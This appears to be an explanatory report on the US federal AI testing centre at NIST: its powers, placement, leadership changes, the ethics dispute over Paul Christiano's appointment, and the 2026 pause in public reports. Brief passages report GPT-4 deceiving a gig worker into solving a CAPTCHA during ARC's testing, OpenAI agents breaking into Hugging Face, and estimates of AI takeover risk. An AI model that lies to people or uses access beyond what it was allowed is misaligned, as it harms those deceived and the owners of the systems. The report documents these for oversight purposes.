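The results have been good but slow. NIST's *What is the National Construction Safety Team (NCST) Act?* listed three completed investigations as of January 2023, into the World Trade Center, a nightclub fire in Rhode Island and a tornado in Joplin, Missouri. NIST told Congress that the Joplin work led to efforts to develop standards and code provisions for tornado-resistant buildings. NIST opened its investigation of the Champlain Towers South collapse in Florida in June 2021 and released findings in June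 2026, but it still had to write the final report and recommendations. A five-year investigation of an AI accident would be nearly useless to developers, who would have replaced the model long before it ended.

The Act does have a useful check on NIST, an outside committee of experts that reviews the investigations and reports to Congress every year. But under the House bill, the commerce secretary would make the annual report on the centre, even though the secretary might be the person interfering with it.

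### Would compulsory powers cost NIST its partners?

NIST has had subpoena powers over building owners for more than 20 years, and companies in other industries have kept working with it. So an agency can have the power to compel some companies and still get voluntary cooperation from others. But building owners have unusually little to fear from these powers. NIST does not decide who was at fault, nobody can use its reports in a lawsuit for damages, and most owners will never deal with an investigation team.

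A frontier developer would deal with the centre every few months, and a bad result might delay a product worth billions of dollars, so the developer would have much more reason to be guarded.

A law could require a developer to hand over a model, but it couldn't easily make the developer's engineers help evaluators test it. Developers now often volunteer models with reduced safeguards, but evaluators also need practical help. When OpenAI's o1 had trouble using tools in the 2024 tests, a quick answer from its engineers could have saved days of work. A company that cooperated only because it had to might do no more than send the files and answer questions through its lawyers.

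Voluntary testing has the opposite weakness, because the company with the most to hide can refuse to take part. If four developers share everything and that company shares nothing, the centre will know least about the model that most needs testing. Compulsory access would be worth some loss of goodwill if it brought that company in.

OpenAI's position suggests that the loss might be smaller than critics fear. After asking for mandatory testing by the centre, it urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Compulsory tests would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and a respected federal test might weaken the case for separate state tests. Still, OpenAI may find it harder to accept a test that delays a launch than to ask for testing.

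Congress could also give another office the power to compel developers. The commerce secretary could order a developer to provide a model, and the centre could test it without enforcement powers of its own. This would resemble the arrangement for information security standards. Developers would still know that the centre's findings might be used against them, but NIST's staff would not issue the orders or fines.

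The American AI Security Act would give the compulsory reviews to the NSA, so NIST would not have to compel developers at all. That would protect NIST's reputation as a neutral partner. But a developer that had just spent 30 days answering the NSA's questions would have less reason to give the same model to the centre voluntarily.

Better technology might ease the conflict a little. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that the centre began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Developers would have one less reason to resist if the centre could run tests without exposing their trade secrets.

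A narrow power to obtain models and records seems unlikely to do much damage to NIST's work on steel, clocks or encryption, because the partners in that work would not be subject to it. The risk is mostly to the centre's relations with a handful of AI developers. Congress could reduce that risk by starting with accidents, where the building precedent fits best. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for instance, a NIST team with subpoena powers could have collected both companies' logs and published what went wrong, without any power to punish either company.

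### Should the centre leave NIST?

The case for keeping the centre in NIST is that the agency has expertise in measurement and that companies trust it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and 25 other organisations made that case to House appropriators in April. Their letter called NIST a "trusted and impartial leader" in technical standards and asked Congress to increase funding for its AI work. The signatories included AI safety groups, universities, the software company Workday and a trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association. In *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Young's office, the association called NIST "uniquely positioned" to develop guidance and benchmarks and urged the Senate to pass the bill that would write the centre into law as part of NIST.

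The trade group's members take part in NIST's AI consortium, and companies understandably like an agency that consults them and cannot fine them. The bill also has support outside industry, including from the Alliance for Secure AI, which argues that American leadership in AI "means nothing if the models we develop can't be trusted".

Critics think the centre doesn't belong in the Commerce Department. According to Transformer's sources, some House members have discussed moving it to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon, partly because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth. A finding that an American model is dangerous could hurt American sales.

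The conflict exists inside NIST as well. The first function Congress lists for the agency is "to assist industry" in developing technology and bringing products to market faster. In 2025 the Department of Commerce also told the centre to work for "US dominance of international AI standards". A centre that has to test American models and help American companies succeed abroad could face pressure to judge those models leniently.

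In most industries the two aims are compatible enough. A steelmaker benefits from accurate measurements because its customers won't buy steel they can't rely on. The aims conflict when an accurate result harms the company and the people at risk are not its customers, as when a test shows that an AI model can help criminals attack a hospital. The AD-X2 case was a simpler version of this conflict, and the pressure came from the commerce secretary's office.

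Moving the centre to a separate Commerce office, one of the options the House bill would let the secretary study, wouldn't remove the conflict, because the centre would still answer to the commerce secretary. It would also lose the layer of NIST management between them. It might gain a larger budget and easier access to the secretary, which could matter more if he supported it.

The Energy Department has national security resources, a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and laboratories whose nuclear weapons experts already work with classified information. But it has some of the same conflict. One of its predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because the two jobs conflicted. The Energy Department inherited much of the promotional side.

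The security agencies know the most about hacking and weapons, and they have the clearances to test for them. They are also used to keeping their findings secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter was overshadowing AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Anthropic would also have good reason to doubt that a Pentagon tester was neutral after the Pentagon's supply-chain label.

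The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes adding a new institution instead of moving the existing one. Commerce would sponsor a federally funded research centre, a type of laboratory that an outside organisation runs for the government under a long-term contract. These laboratories can usually hire faster and pay more than the civil service. NIST already sponsors one for cybersecurity, which MITRE operates.

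This would help with the shortage of staff, but the laboratory would still depend on Commerce for its contract. The proposal also gives it several jobs, including finding security risks, promoting American AI abroad and helping with export controls, so it would reproduce the conflict of missions in a larger organisation.

None of the alternatives is clearly better than NIST for testing that depends on trust and has its results published. The security agencies have a stronger claim to the classified work, but they can already take part in it under the centre's agreements with developers. A move would also take time, and the centre might lose some of its few experts. Congress would probably achieve more by keeping the centre in NIST, funding it and requiring it to publish.

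### Doubts about a federal role

Some people question whether the government should have much of a role in testing. The Cato Institute objects that the present arrangements, which it calls "an informal, ad hoc evaluation process", are unpredictable. It wants companies to know in advance what they must do before they can distribute a model.

That is an argument for writing the rules down, and Cato recognises in its analysis that the June draft of the Great American AI Act was meant to provide a more stable system. The same reasoning gives less support to the House bill, which would make the centre permanent without setting out for developers what result is good enough or what officials elsewhere in the government might do with a bad one.

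In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, questioned what role government testing would have when developers hire outside evaluators. The centre can use classified information that most private evaluators never see, and developers do not pay its salaries. Under the House bill, though, AI companies could limit the centre's access or end its work whenever they liked, as they can with private evaluators.

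## Why was Paul Christiano's appointment disputed?

In April 2024, Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the centre, then called AISI. He had founded an organisation that tested AI models for dangerous abilities and had said publicly that AI might one day kill most people. A month before NIST announced the appointment, VentureBeat reported that some of the agency's staff were threatening to resign over it.

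### From OpenAI to NIST

Christiano has a mathematics degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he led research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, so his best-known safety work also helped make AI a commercial success.

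In April 2021 Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley that focuses on theoretical research. ARC later added an evaluation team under Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the team tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and get money without human help. It could not, but in one exercise it persuaded a worker on an online jobs site to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by claiming to have poor eyesight.

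The team became an independent non-profit, METR, in December 2023. People sometimes call Christiano METR's founder, which is slightly inaccurate. He founded the organisation in which METR began, and NIST credits him with launching the initiative, but Barnes led the team and has run METR since.

Anthropic had also named Christiano one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, but they can elect a growing part of its board, eventually a majority. He left the trust in April 2024 to join AISI.

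The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced Christiano's new post on 16 April. NIST wrote that he would "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models", focusing on "capabilities of national security concern". He would also contribute guidance on such tests and on ways to reduce the risks they revealed. This was the institute's main testing job, and Elizabeth Kelly remained its director.

### Did NIST staff threaten to resign?

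VentureBeat's report relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". It did not specify whether they worked at NIST, or how many people had threatened to leave. NIST employs more than 3,000 people, so a threat by two of them would be far less serious than a threat by two hundred. VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but had received no replies by publication.

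The sources were right that Christiano was about to get a senior job at the institute, so they probably knew something about the hiring, but that doesn't make them reliable judges of how the rest of the staff felt.

Ars Technica covered the official announcement in April. Its article, which Slashdot reposted, described the staff opposition as "rumors" and cited only the VentureBeat story as evidence. Neither outlet named anyone who had resigned, and no resignation over the appointment seems to have been confirmed since.

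Some NIST scientists were probably unhappy with the appointment. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who partly defended it, told VentureBeat on the record that he understood their apprehension. But the public evidence is not enough to show that staff revolted.

### A hurried appointment

One of VentureBeat's sources claimed that officials had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known until that day. VentureBeat also said the choice reportedly came directly from Raimondo.

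Kaushik answered on X that a quick hire "should be celebrated not frowned upon" because President Biden's executive order had set aggressive deadlines. The order gave NIST 270 days to produce some of its AI guidance, and over four months had passed by the time of the VentureBeat report.

Ordinary federal hiring would have used up much of the remaining time. An agency normally advertises a job, rates the applicants and gives preference to military veterans, which takes about 100 days on average. In December 2023 the government's personnel office gave agencies two faster routes for AI jobs. Direct hiring lets an agency skip the rating and the veterans' preference, but it must still give public notice of the job. An "excepted" appointment lets an agency hire for AI work outside the usual competition.

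NIST did not say in its announcement which route it used to appoint Christiano. Either could have been fast and legal. The more serious complaint is that colleagues apparently heard nothing about the choice until it was nearly final. VentureBeat called the post "non-political", which normally means that officials fill it on merit and the appointee can stay when the president changes. If the commerce secretary picked Christiano herself, as the sources claimed, the staff had some reason to ask how the agency had compared him with other candidates.

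### Effective altruism

VentureBeat's sources said employees feared that Christiano's links with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. Longtermism, which many effective altruists accept, gives great weight to the welfare of future generations. Both put a high priority on preventing human extinction, and many effective altruists consider AI one of the most likely causes.

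By 2024 effective altruism had a bad reputation among some people. One of its best-known donors, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. In a fairly hostile introduction to the movement, VentureBeat wrote that "many" people thought it had become "cult-like".

The critics' better argument was that worrying about extinction took attention away from present harms, such as biased software and misinformation. AISI had a broad mission in 2024 that included discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated content, so leaders who all worried about extinction might have neglected half of it.

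But the institute's leadership was more varied than that. Christiano was one of seven people on the executive team described in NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Elham Tabassi, who had coordinated the AI RMF, was chief technology officer. Rob Reich, on leave from Stanford University, advised on human-centred AI, and Mark Latonero had helped to draft Biden's order. Christiano's job was to test for severe dangers because the administration had defined it that way. A different head of AI safety would have had much the same duties, so someone who thought the government should spend less on those dangers really disagreed with the order.

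### Forecasts of catastrophe

Ars Technica reported that some people feared an "AI doomer" would encourage unscientific thinking at NIST. It quoted Christiano as saying on the Bankless podcast in 2023 that there was "something like a 10-20 percent chance of AI takeover" in which humans die. He also said that the chance of doom might approach "50-50" shortly after AI systems reached human level.

The higher figure is easy to mistake for an even chance that AI would kill everyone. In a blog post from the same spring, Christiano put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%. He put the chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly spoiled its future by then at 46%, which included many cases where most people would survive.

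These numbers are still nothing like NIST's usual products. A laboratory can trace its measurement of a steel sample to a reference that other laboratories share, but nobody can check a 20% chance of an event that has never happened. By September 2026, Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) himself described these figures as subjective beliefs and said he had no model "that produces precise or stable estimates".

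Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). It is hard to tell from such rough estimates whether the two statements are consistent or he had become more worried.

Whether such beliefs disqualify a tester depends on how they could affect his tests. They could influence which abilities he chooses to test, how hard he works to get the best performance out of a model, and how he describes a middling result, though they can't change how many hacking challenges a model solves. A tester who thought AI was harmless could make the opposite mistakes. Written test plans and published test settings would help expose either kind of mistake.

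The first tests AISI published after Christiano arrived, run jointly with UK AISI, were of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI reported that the model did no better than an older one on its hacking challenges. That report is some evidence against the critics' fear of alarmism, though neither institute said which parts of the work were Christiano's.

Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the tasks that the executive order had set, including those on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science, so he was not an obvious expert on these dangers, but AISI could get that knowledge from other agencies. Experience of testing an unreleased frontier model was much harder to find in early 2024, and Christiano had founded one of the few organisations that had done it.

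Kaushik also had reservations, saying that testing for "hypothetical risks from general purpose models" was unfamiliar work for an agency used to well-grounded measurement. He said he hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it caused NIST's best scientists to quit.

### Ties to the organisations he would test

Christiano's work for AI companies was the most likely source of a conflict of interest, but neither VentureBeat nor Ars Technica treated it as a main objection. AISI's first two testing agreements were with OpenAI, where he had worked, and Anthropic, where he had been a trustee until four months earlier. METR, which grew out of his evaluation team, might also want a contract with the institute or a say in its guidance.

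Christiano seems not to have had a financial conflict of interest involving OpenAI. The forum LessWrong hosts a copy of his 2026 statement, *personal statement on joining the openai board*. In the discussion below it, someone writing in the first person, evidently Christiano, says that he had no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and had none in 2026.

In the same reply, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement. Other commenters were concerned because the agreement barred former employees from disparaging the company. He acknowledged that he had not discussed it publicly before, though he disagreed with the legal analysis one of them had cited. In May 2024, a month after his appointment, OpenAI said it would release former employees from their non-disparagement promises. A court would probably have refused to enforce the promise against a government test report in any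 case. Still, AISI was about to test OpenAI's models, and the public could reasonably have expected to hear of the agreement when he was appointed.

The practical defence of the appointment is that hardly anyone with relevant experience lacked such ties. Almost everyone who had tested frontier models before release had worked for a developer, for an organisation that depended on developers for access to models, or for UK AISI. NIST could have limited itself to people with no connections to the field, but they would have had to learn the job first.

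### The planned RAND grant

In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already complained to NIST about how the new institute chose its partners. Their letter concerned research grants that NIST was planning in connection with AISI. Politico, as quoted by VentureBeat, reported that they "chastised the agency for a lack of transparency" about the grants and for not announcing a competition for them.

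The complaint centred on a possible grant to the RAND Corporation, a large think tank that has advised the government since the 1940s. RAND had expertise from its long experience of nuclear strategy and its growing AI group, but it also had ties to effective altruism. Politico had reported that RAND received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, served with Christiano on Anthropic's trust until that month, when he stepped down to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work.

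These connections don't show that anyone at NIST acted improperly. Overlaps are common in a small field, and RAND might well have won an open competition. But without one, a rival university could not have offered to do the work better or more cheaply, and outsiders could not have seen what NIST was looking for. Agencies can sometimes award money without a competition if they justify it, for example by showing that only one organisation can do the work, but that would have been hard to show for AI safety research in general.

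The dispute over grants came before Christiano joined NIST and was not about him. It probably made his appointment look worse, because VentureBeat had already written about a "widening web" of effective altruists around AI policy and mentioned the RAND letter again in its story about him. NIST could address a complaint about grants by advertising them, but a complaint about an official's connections raises the question of which decisions he should stay out of.

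### What the ethics rules cover

Two federal rules are most relevant here. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars an official from taking a substantial part in a particular matter, such as a contract or a test, if he knows that it will affect his financial interests. Those interests include his spouse's, his minor children's, and those of any organisation that he serves as a director or employee or is negotiating with for a job. A violation carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if it was wilful. An agency can waive the ban when the interest is too small to matter.

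The impartiality rule, 5 CFR § 2635.502, also applies when an organisation with which the official has a "covered relationship" is a party to the matter. These relationships include those with any organisation he has worked for, or served as a director or trustee, in the past year. If a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt his impartiality, he should not take part unless the agency authorises it. The agency may do so if its need for him outweighs the concern about his impartiality.

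Suppose a researcher called Dr Hale founded Lantern, a non-profit evaluation organisation. She resigned as its director on 1 April 2024 and joined the centre two weeks later. In September her boss asks her to choose the winner of a $2 million contract for testing models, and Lantern applies. What she has to do depends on her exact connection with it:

| Dr Hale's connection with Lantern | Criminal statute | Impartiality rule |
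|---|---|---|
| She is still an unpaid member of its board | She must stay out | Also applies |
| She has left, but Lantern can pay her a $50,000 debt only if it wins | She must stay out | Also applies |
| She has left, and Lantern owes her nothing | Does not apply | Until April 2025 she should stay out unless the centre authorises her |
| She left in 2022 | Does not apply | Applies only if other circumstances raise doubts |
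| She never worked there but shares its founder's beliefs | Does not apply | Beliefs alone are not a reason to stay out |

Neither rule mentions founders. Dr Hale might care about Lantern's success for the rest of her life, but once she has been gone a year and has no financial stake in it, having created it does not automatically disqualify her. A cautious ethics official would still ask her to stay out of decisions about Lantern, using a general clause for other circumstances that raise doubts about her impartiality.

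Her recusal might not solve the problem, because the decision would probably fall to her deputy, who knows that she founded Lantern and writes his performance reviews. The centre would do better to give the decision to someone outside her team.

**General guidance** is harder to control than a contract because the impartiality rule applies only to matters that involve specific parties. If Dr Hale wrote a guide recommending that every developer hire an outside evaluator, Lantern might gain far more than $2 million in new business, but the rule would not cover the guide, which would involve no particular applicant or contract. The criminal statute would not stop her either if she had no financial interest in Lantern.

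The rules deliberately leave out shared beliefs. Nothing in the impartiality rule should keep an employee out of a matter because of his "political, religious, or moral views". This protection is sensible, since an agency that could remove people for their philosophy could use that power against anyone it disliked. It also means that ethics law could not address the fear reported most prominently in 2024, that effective altruism would affect Christiano's judgement. NIST could address it through open methods, outside review and a mix of staff.

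### How the rules applied to Christiano

By April 2024 Christiano had been away from OpenAI for about three years and had no equity in it, so neither rule would automatically have kept him from testing its models. ARC was a more recent employer, so he should have stayed out of any contract or grant involving it for a year after he left, unless NIST authorised him to take part.

METR's status as a former employer is less clear. It had separated from ARC four months before Christiano joined the government, and it might not have counted if he had held no position at METR itself. Most people would probably still have doubted his impartiality if he had awarded METR a contract.

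Christiano had been a trustee of the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors, and the institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet within about six months of his leaving the trust. A reasonable person might well have doubted his impartiality, although a lawyer could argue that his relationship was with the trust and not with Anthropic. The safer course was therefore for NIST either to keep him out of that test or to authorise him in writing to take part. NIST's announcement and its page on Christiano mention no recusals, and an agency generally does not have to publish such an authorisation.

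Political appointees faced a stricter rule at the time. Biden's ethics pledge barred them for two years from working on matters involving recent employers. The pledge did not cover ordinary civil servants or experts in non-political posts, even those with more influence over a model's test than most political appointees had.

Financial disclosure reports list income, assets and outside positions, but they would not show whom an official trusts or agrees with. Officials whose salary was above a threshold, about $148,000 in 2024, file reports that the public can request. Many others file confidential reports that only their agency sees.

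NIST could have answered much of the criticism by publishing a one-page statement of which organisations' affairs Christiano would stay out of, for how long, and who would decide in his place.

### His work at the centre and his seat at OpenAI

Christiano stayed at the institute after the president changed in January 2025 and after the institute was renamed that June. His title changed at some point from head of AI safety to senior technical adviser. He lasted much longer than Collin Burns, the former Anthropic researcher whom the White House removed as director within days in 2026.

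Little is public about his day-to-day work. The OpenAI Foundation says he worked on evaluating frontier models, including for abilities that matter to national security, and on ways to reduce the risks.

The foundation published that description on 9 September 2026, when it appointed him to its board. The foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI's main company. Christiano also joined the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. A commenter on LessWrong quoted OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, under which the committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The centre, which had employed him to test such models, does not have that power.

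A footnote to the announcement said that, as a senior technical adviser, he would recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". The criminal statute probably requires most of this. As a director of the foundation, he has to treat its financial interests as his own when he acts for the government, and the foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The value of that stake could fall if an OpenAI model did poorly in an evaluation, and rise if a competitor's model did.

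The statute also applies before the appointment, from the time an official starts negotiating for an outside position such as a board seat. The announcement omits when the talks began and whether he stepped back from model tests at that point. In July, the centre had published a comparison that included OpenAI's GPT-5.5. There is no sign that he worked on it while discussing the board seat, but outsiders cannot check, which is a good reason for agencies to publish the dates of recusals by senior staff.

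Some of the sharpest criticism in September came from people who shared his fears about AI. One commenter on LessWrong, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that AI companies had "heavily captured" the AI safety field and thought Christiano would no longer speak honestly about them. Another thought technical work for OpenAI was unethical but his role was defensible, and trusted him to resign publicly if the company misbehaved. Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge every developer by behaviour they could verify from outside.

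It is unclear whether he still works for the centre. The foundation used the present tense for his government job in September, and its footnote on recusals would make little sense if he had already left. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), published the same day, says he "served as" an adviser. In mid-November Patel introduced him as the head of ARC and described his government work as past work. Patel also wrongly called him the former head of the whole institute, so this introduction isn't strong evidence about his current status. If he still held the post in early December 2026, the recusal would have kept him out of the model tests that NIST had hired him to run.

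## Who has led the centre since 2025, and who directs it now?

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been the centre's acting head since July 2026. In a story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre still had no permanent director, and there was no public sign of an appointment by 4 December. Two White House officials have also gained a say in the centre's work, so it isn't fully clear who directs it.

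| Head | Time in charge | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Until February 2025 | She left soon after the change of president |
| Collin Burns | About four days in April 2026 | The administration replaced him |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | He resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Still in charge in November 2026 |

The table has a fourteen-month gap between Kelly and Burns, and news reports on the later changes don't name anyone who ran the centre in that time. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. That count probably includes Kelly, although she left seventeen months before Fall.

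### The cuts feared in February 2025

Kelly announced her departure in early February 2025 and later went to work for Anthropic. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had stepped down at the start of the year, so neither NIST nor the centre (then called AISI) had a permanent head.

Two weeks after Kelly's announcement, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The planned cuts targeted employees on probation, which typically lasts a year in federal jobs. Most of AISI's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). A 15% cut across NIST could therefore have removed most of its AI testers.

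The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had given little sign that he wanted this. At his confirmation hearing he praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and said he favoured a "light-touch" approach based on standards. The AI Safety Institute survived, and Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new mission that June.

### Why did Collin Burns last four days?

Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Commerce Department chose him to run the centre in April 2026 and replaced him with Fall almost immediately.

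According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials had asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had recently applied its supply-chain label to Anthropic, after the company refused to give it unrestricted use of its models.

The department's version appeared in the conservative Daily Signal on 23 April. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had selected Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process". An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. An earlier version of the article said that Burns would leave the centre, which implies that he had already joined.

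These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Burns could have been the director while still going through onboarding, as most new employees are in their first week. The department also gave no reason for its change of direction, and its statement doesn't contradict the Post's explanation.

Many later accounts repeat that explanation, but they may all depend on the Post's reporting. For example, in a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna stated as fact that the administration had ousted Burns after four days, but wrote only that "many believe" the motive was hostility towards Anthropic (Khanna, 2026). That caution seems right, because no official has confirmed the Post's explanation on the record, although it is the most likely one given the timing and the lack of any other.

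If the explanation is correct, it also suggests poor coordination between the Commerce Department and the White House. CVs normally list former employers, so the department presumably knew about the Anthropic job when it chose Burns. It either did not expect the White House to object or did not ask whether it would.

Caution about Burns was reasonable, because the impartiality rule would normally have kept him out of tests of Anthropic's models for a year after he left the company. A director who can't discuss a leading developer is less useful. But the department could have made that argument openly, or put a deputy in charge of Anthropic's models, and its statement didn't mention a conflict of interest. The centre also kept Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, as a senior adviser.

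The government had not rejected Anthropic's technology altogether. According to an Axios report that Mitchell cited, the NSA was using Mythos Preview when only about 40 organisations had access to it. A government that uses a company's most dangerous model particularly needs people who understand how that company builds and tests its systems.

### Was Chris Fall only an interim director?

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and held several posts at the Office of Naval Research. He then spent three years as a vice president at MITRE and was advising the deputy commerce secretary when he got the job.

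On Monday 20 July, about three months after Chris Fall took over, the Commerce Department confirmed that he had resigned. NDTV reported in *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* that the administration had not disclosed why. Bennet (2026) reported a partial explanation in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, where an unnamed department official said everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was interim.

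In April, the department's spokesman called Fall "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring, but did not mention a time limit.

Still, the official's claim has some support. Bennet also reported that Raman had spent recent weeks evaluating candidates for the permanent job, so the search had apparently begun before the resignation became public. NIST (2026) had announced Raman's confirmation as director only on 6 July. He may have been carrying out a plan made in April, or he may have decided on arrival that the centre needed someone else.

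Even if Fall was only meant to be an interim director, that doesn't explain why he left when he did. An interim director would normally stay until a successor was ready, and none was ready when Fall left. That week, the administration was debating whether to restrict Chinese models after the release of Kimi K3, but nothing published shows that he left over that dispute.

Commerce officials expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. Sixteen weeks later, they still hadn't done so.

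Raman was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he joined NIST. He is both the centre's acting head and the person its head would normally report to, which removes a layer of management between the centre's staff and the commerce secretary. He also has to run the rest of NIST. But he is harder to push out quietly than Burns was, because the Senate confirmed him as NIST's director and would have to confirm his replacement.

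### When did the public reports stop?

The centre published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. The Journal named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre could still test models and share its findings inside the government.

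Officials worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The pause was to apply while agencies carried out the executive order of 2 June. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

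The security concern is reasonable for some material. A detailed account of how a model broke into a server could help an attacker do the same, but knowing that the model solved 71% of a set of hacking challenges would help very little. Developers often publish such figures themselves. The centre could have published the scores and withheld the methods.

It is also unclear why the pause lasted. The White House said on 3 August that the order's testing framework was final, so a pause tied to implementing the order should have ended around then, or at least become much narrower. But in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

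The centre had not completely stopped publishing model assessments, since its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. Most likely, officials ordered a pause in early June but made exceptions for those two Chinese models, and the centre then issued guidance but no further model assessments before the Associated Press story. Officials may have made the exceptions because they mainly wanted to avoid publishing reports on American models, or because they saw political value in reports on Chinese ones, but no public document explains the choice.

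### The letters from Congress

The Associated Press dated Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, but at least one senator asked earlier. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). His office released the letter four days later under the headline "Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

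Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the agency to work with the centre. He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The report on GLM-5.2 appeared three weeks after his letter, though there is no evidence that he prompted it.

Two letters followed in August:

- On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, including Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross. The letter, U.S. Senate (2026), was about how the administration decides to restrict access to models, following its action against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.
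- On 13 August Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about the centre's lack of a permanent leader. He also asked why it had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

In House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), Khanna complained of a gap in what the centre's latest work covered, not of an end to all reports. The June instruction probably didn't create that gap, because the DeepSeek V4 Pro report of 1 May already lacked results on political content. The centre may have dropped the subject to save effort, because critics had attacked its earlier measure, or because someone told it to.

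None of the three letters appears to have received a public answer by early December. Outside Congress, the non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. But Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

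Officials can usually ignore letters from members of Congress in the minority. When Democrats take over in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. According to Lau and colleagues, they have promised oversight of subjects including the White House's ties with industry. A committee could ask for the June instruction, which would show who gave it, which reports it covered and whether it had an end date.

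### The new line to the White House

On paper, the centre's officials answer to Raman, who answers to Lutnick, who answers to the president. During 2026, a second reporting line developed alongside this one.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters, in a summary carried by CNA, said the three officials' names had not been disclosed. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

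Six months before the report was April, when Burns joined and left the centre. If that date is right, White House officials were already helping to run the centre when Burns left, or began to very soon afterwards. Their involvement would also help to explain how Cairncross could tell a unit of the Commerce Department to stop publishing in June.

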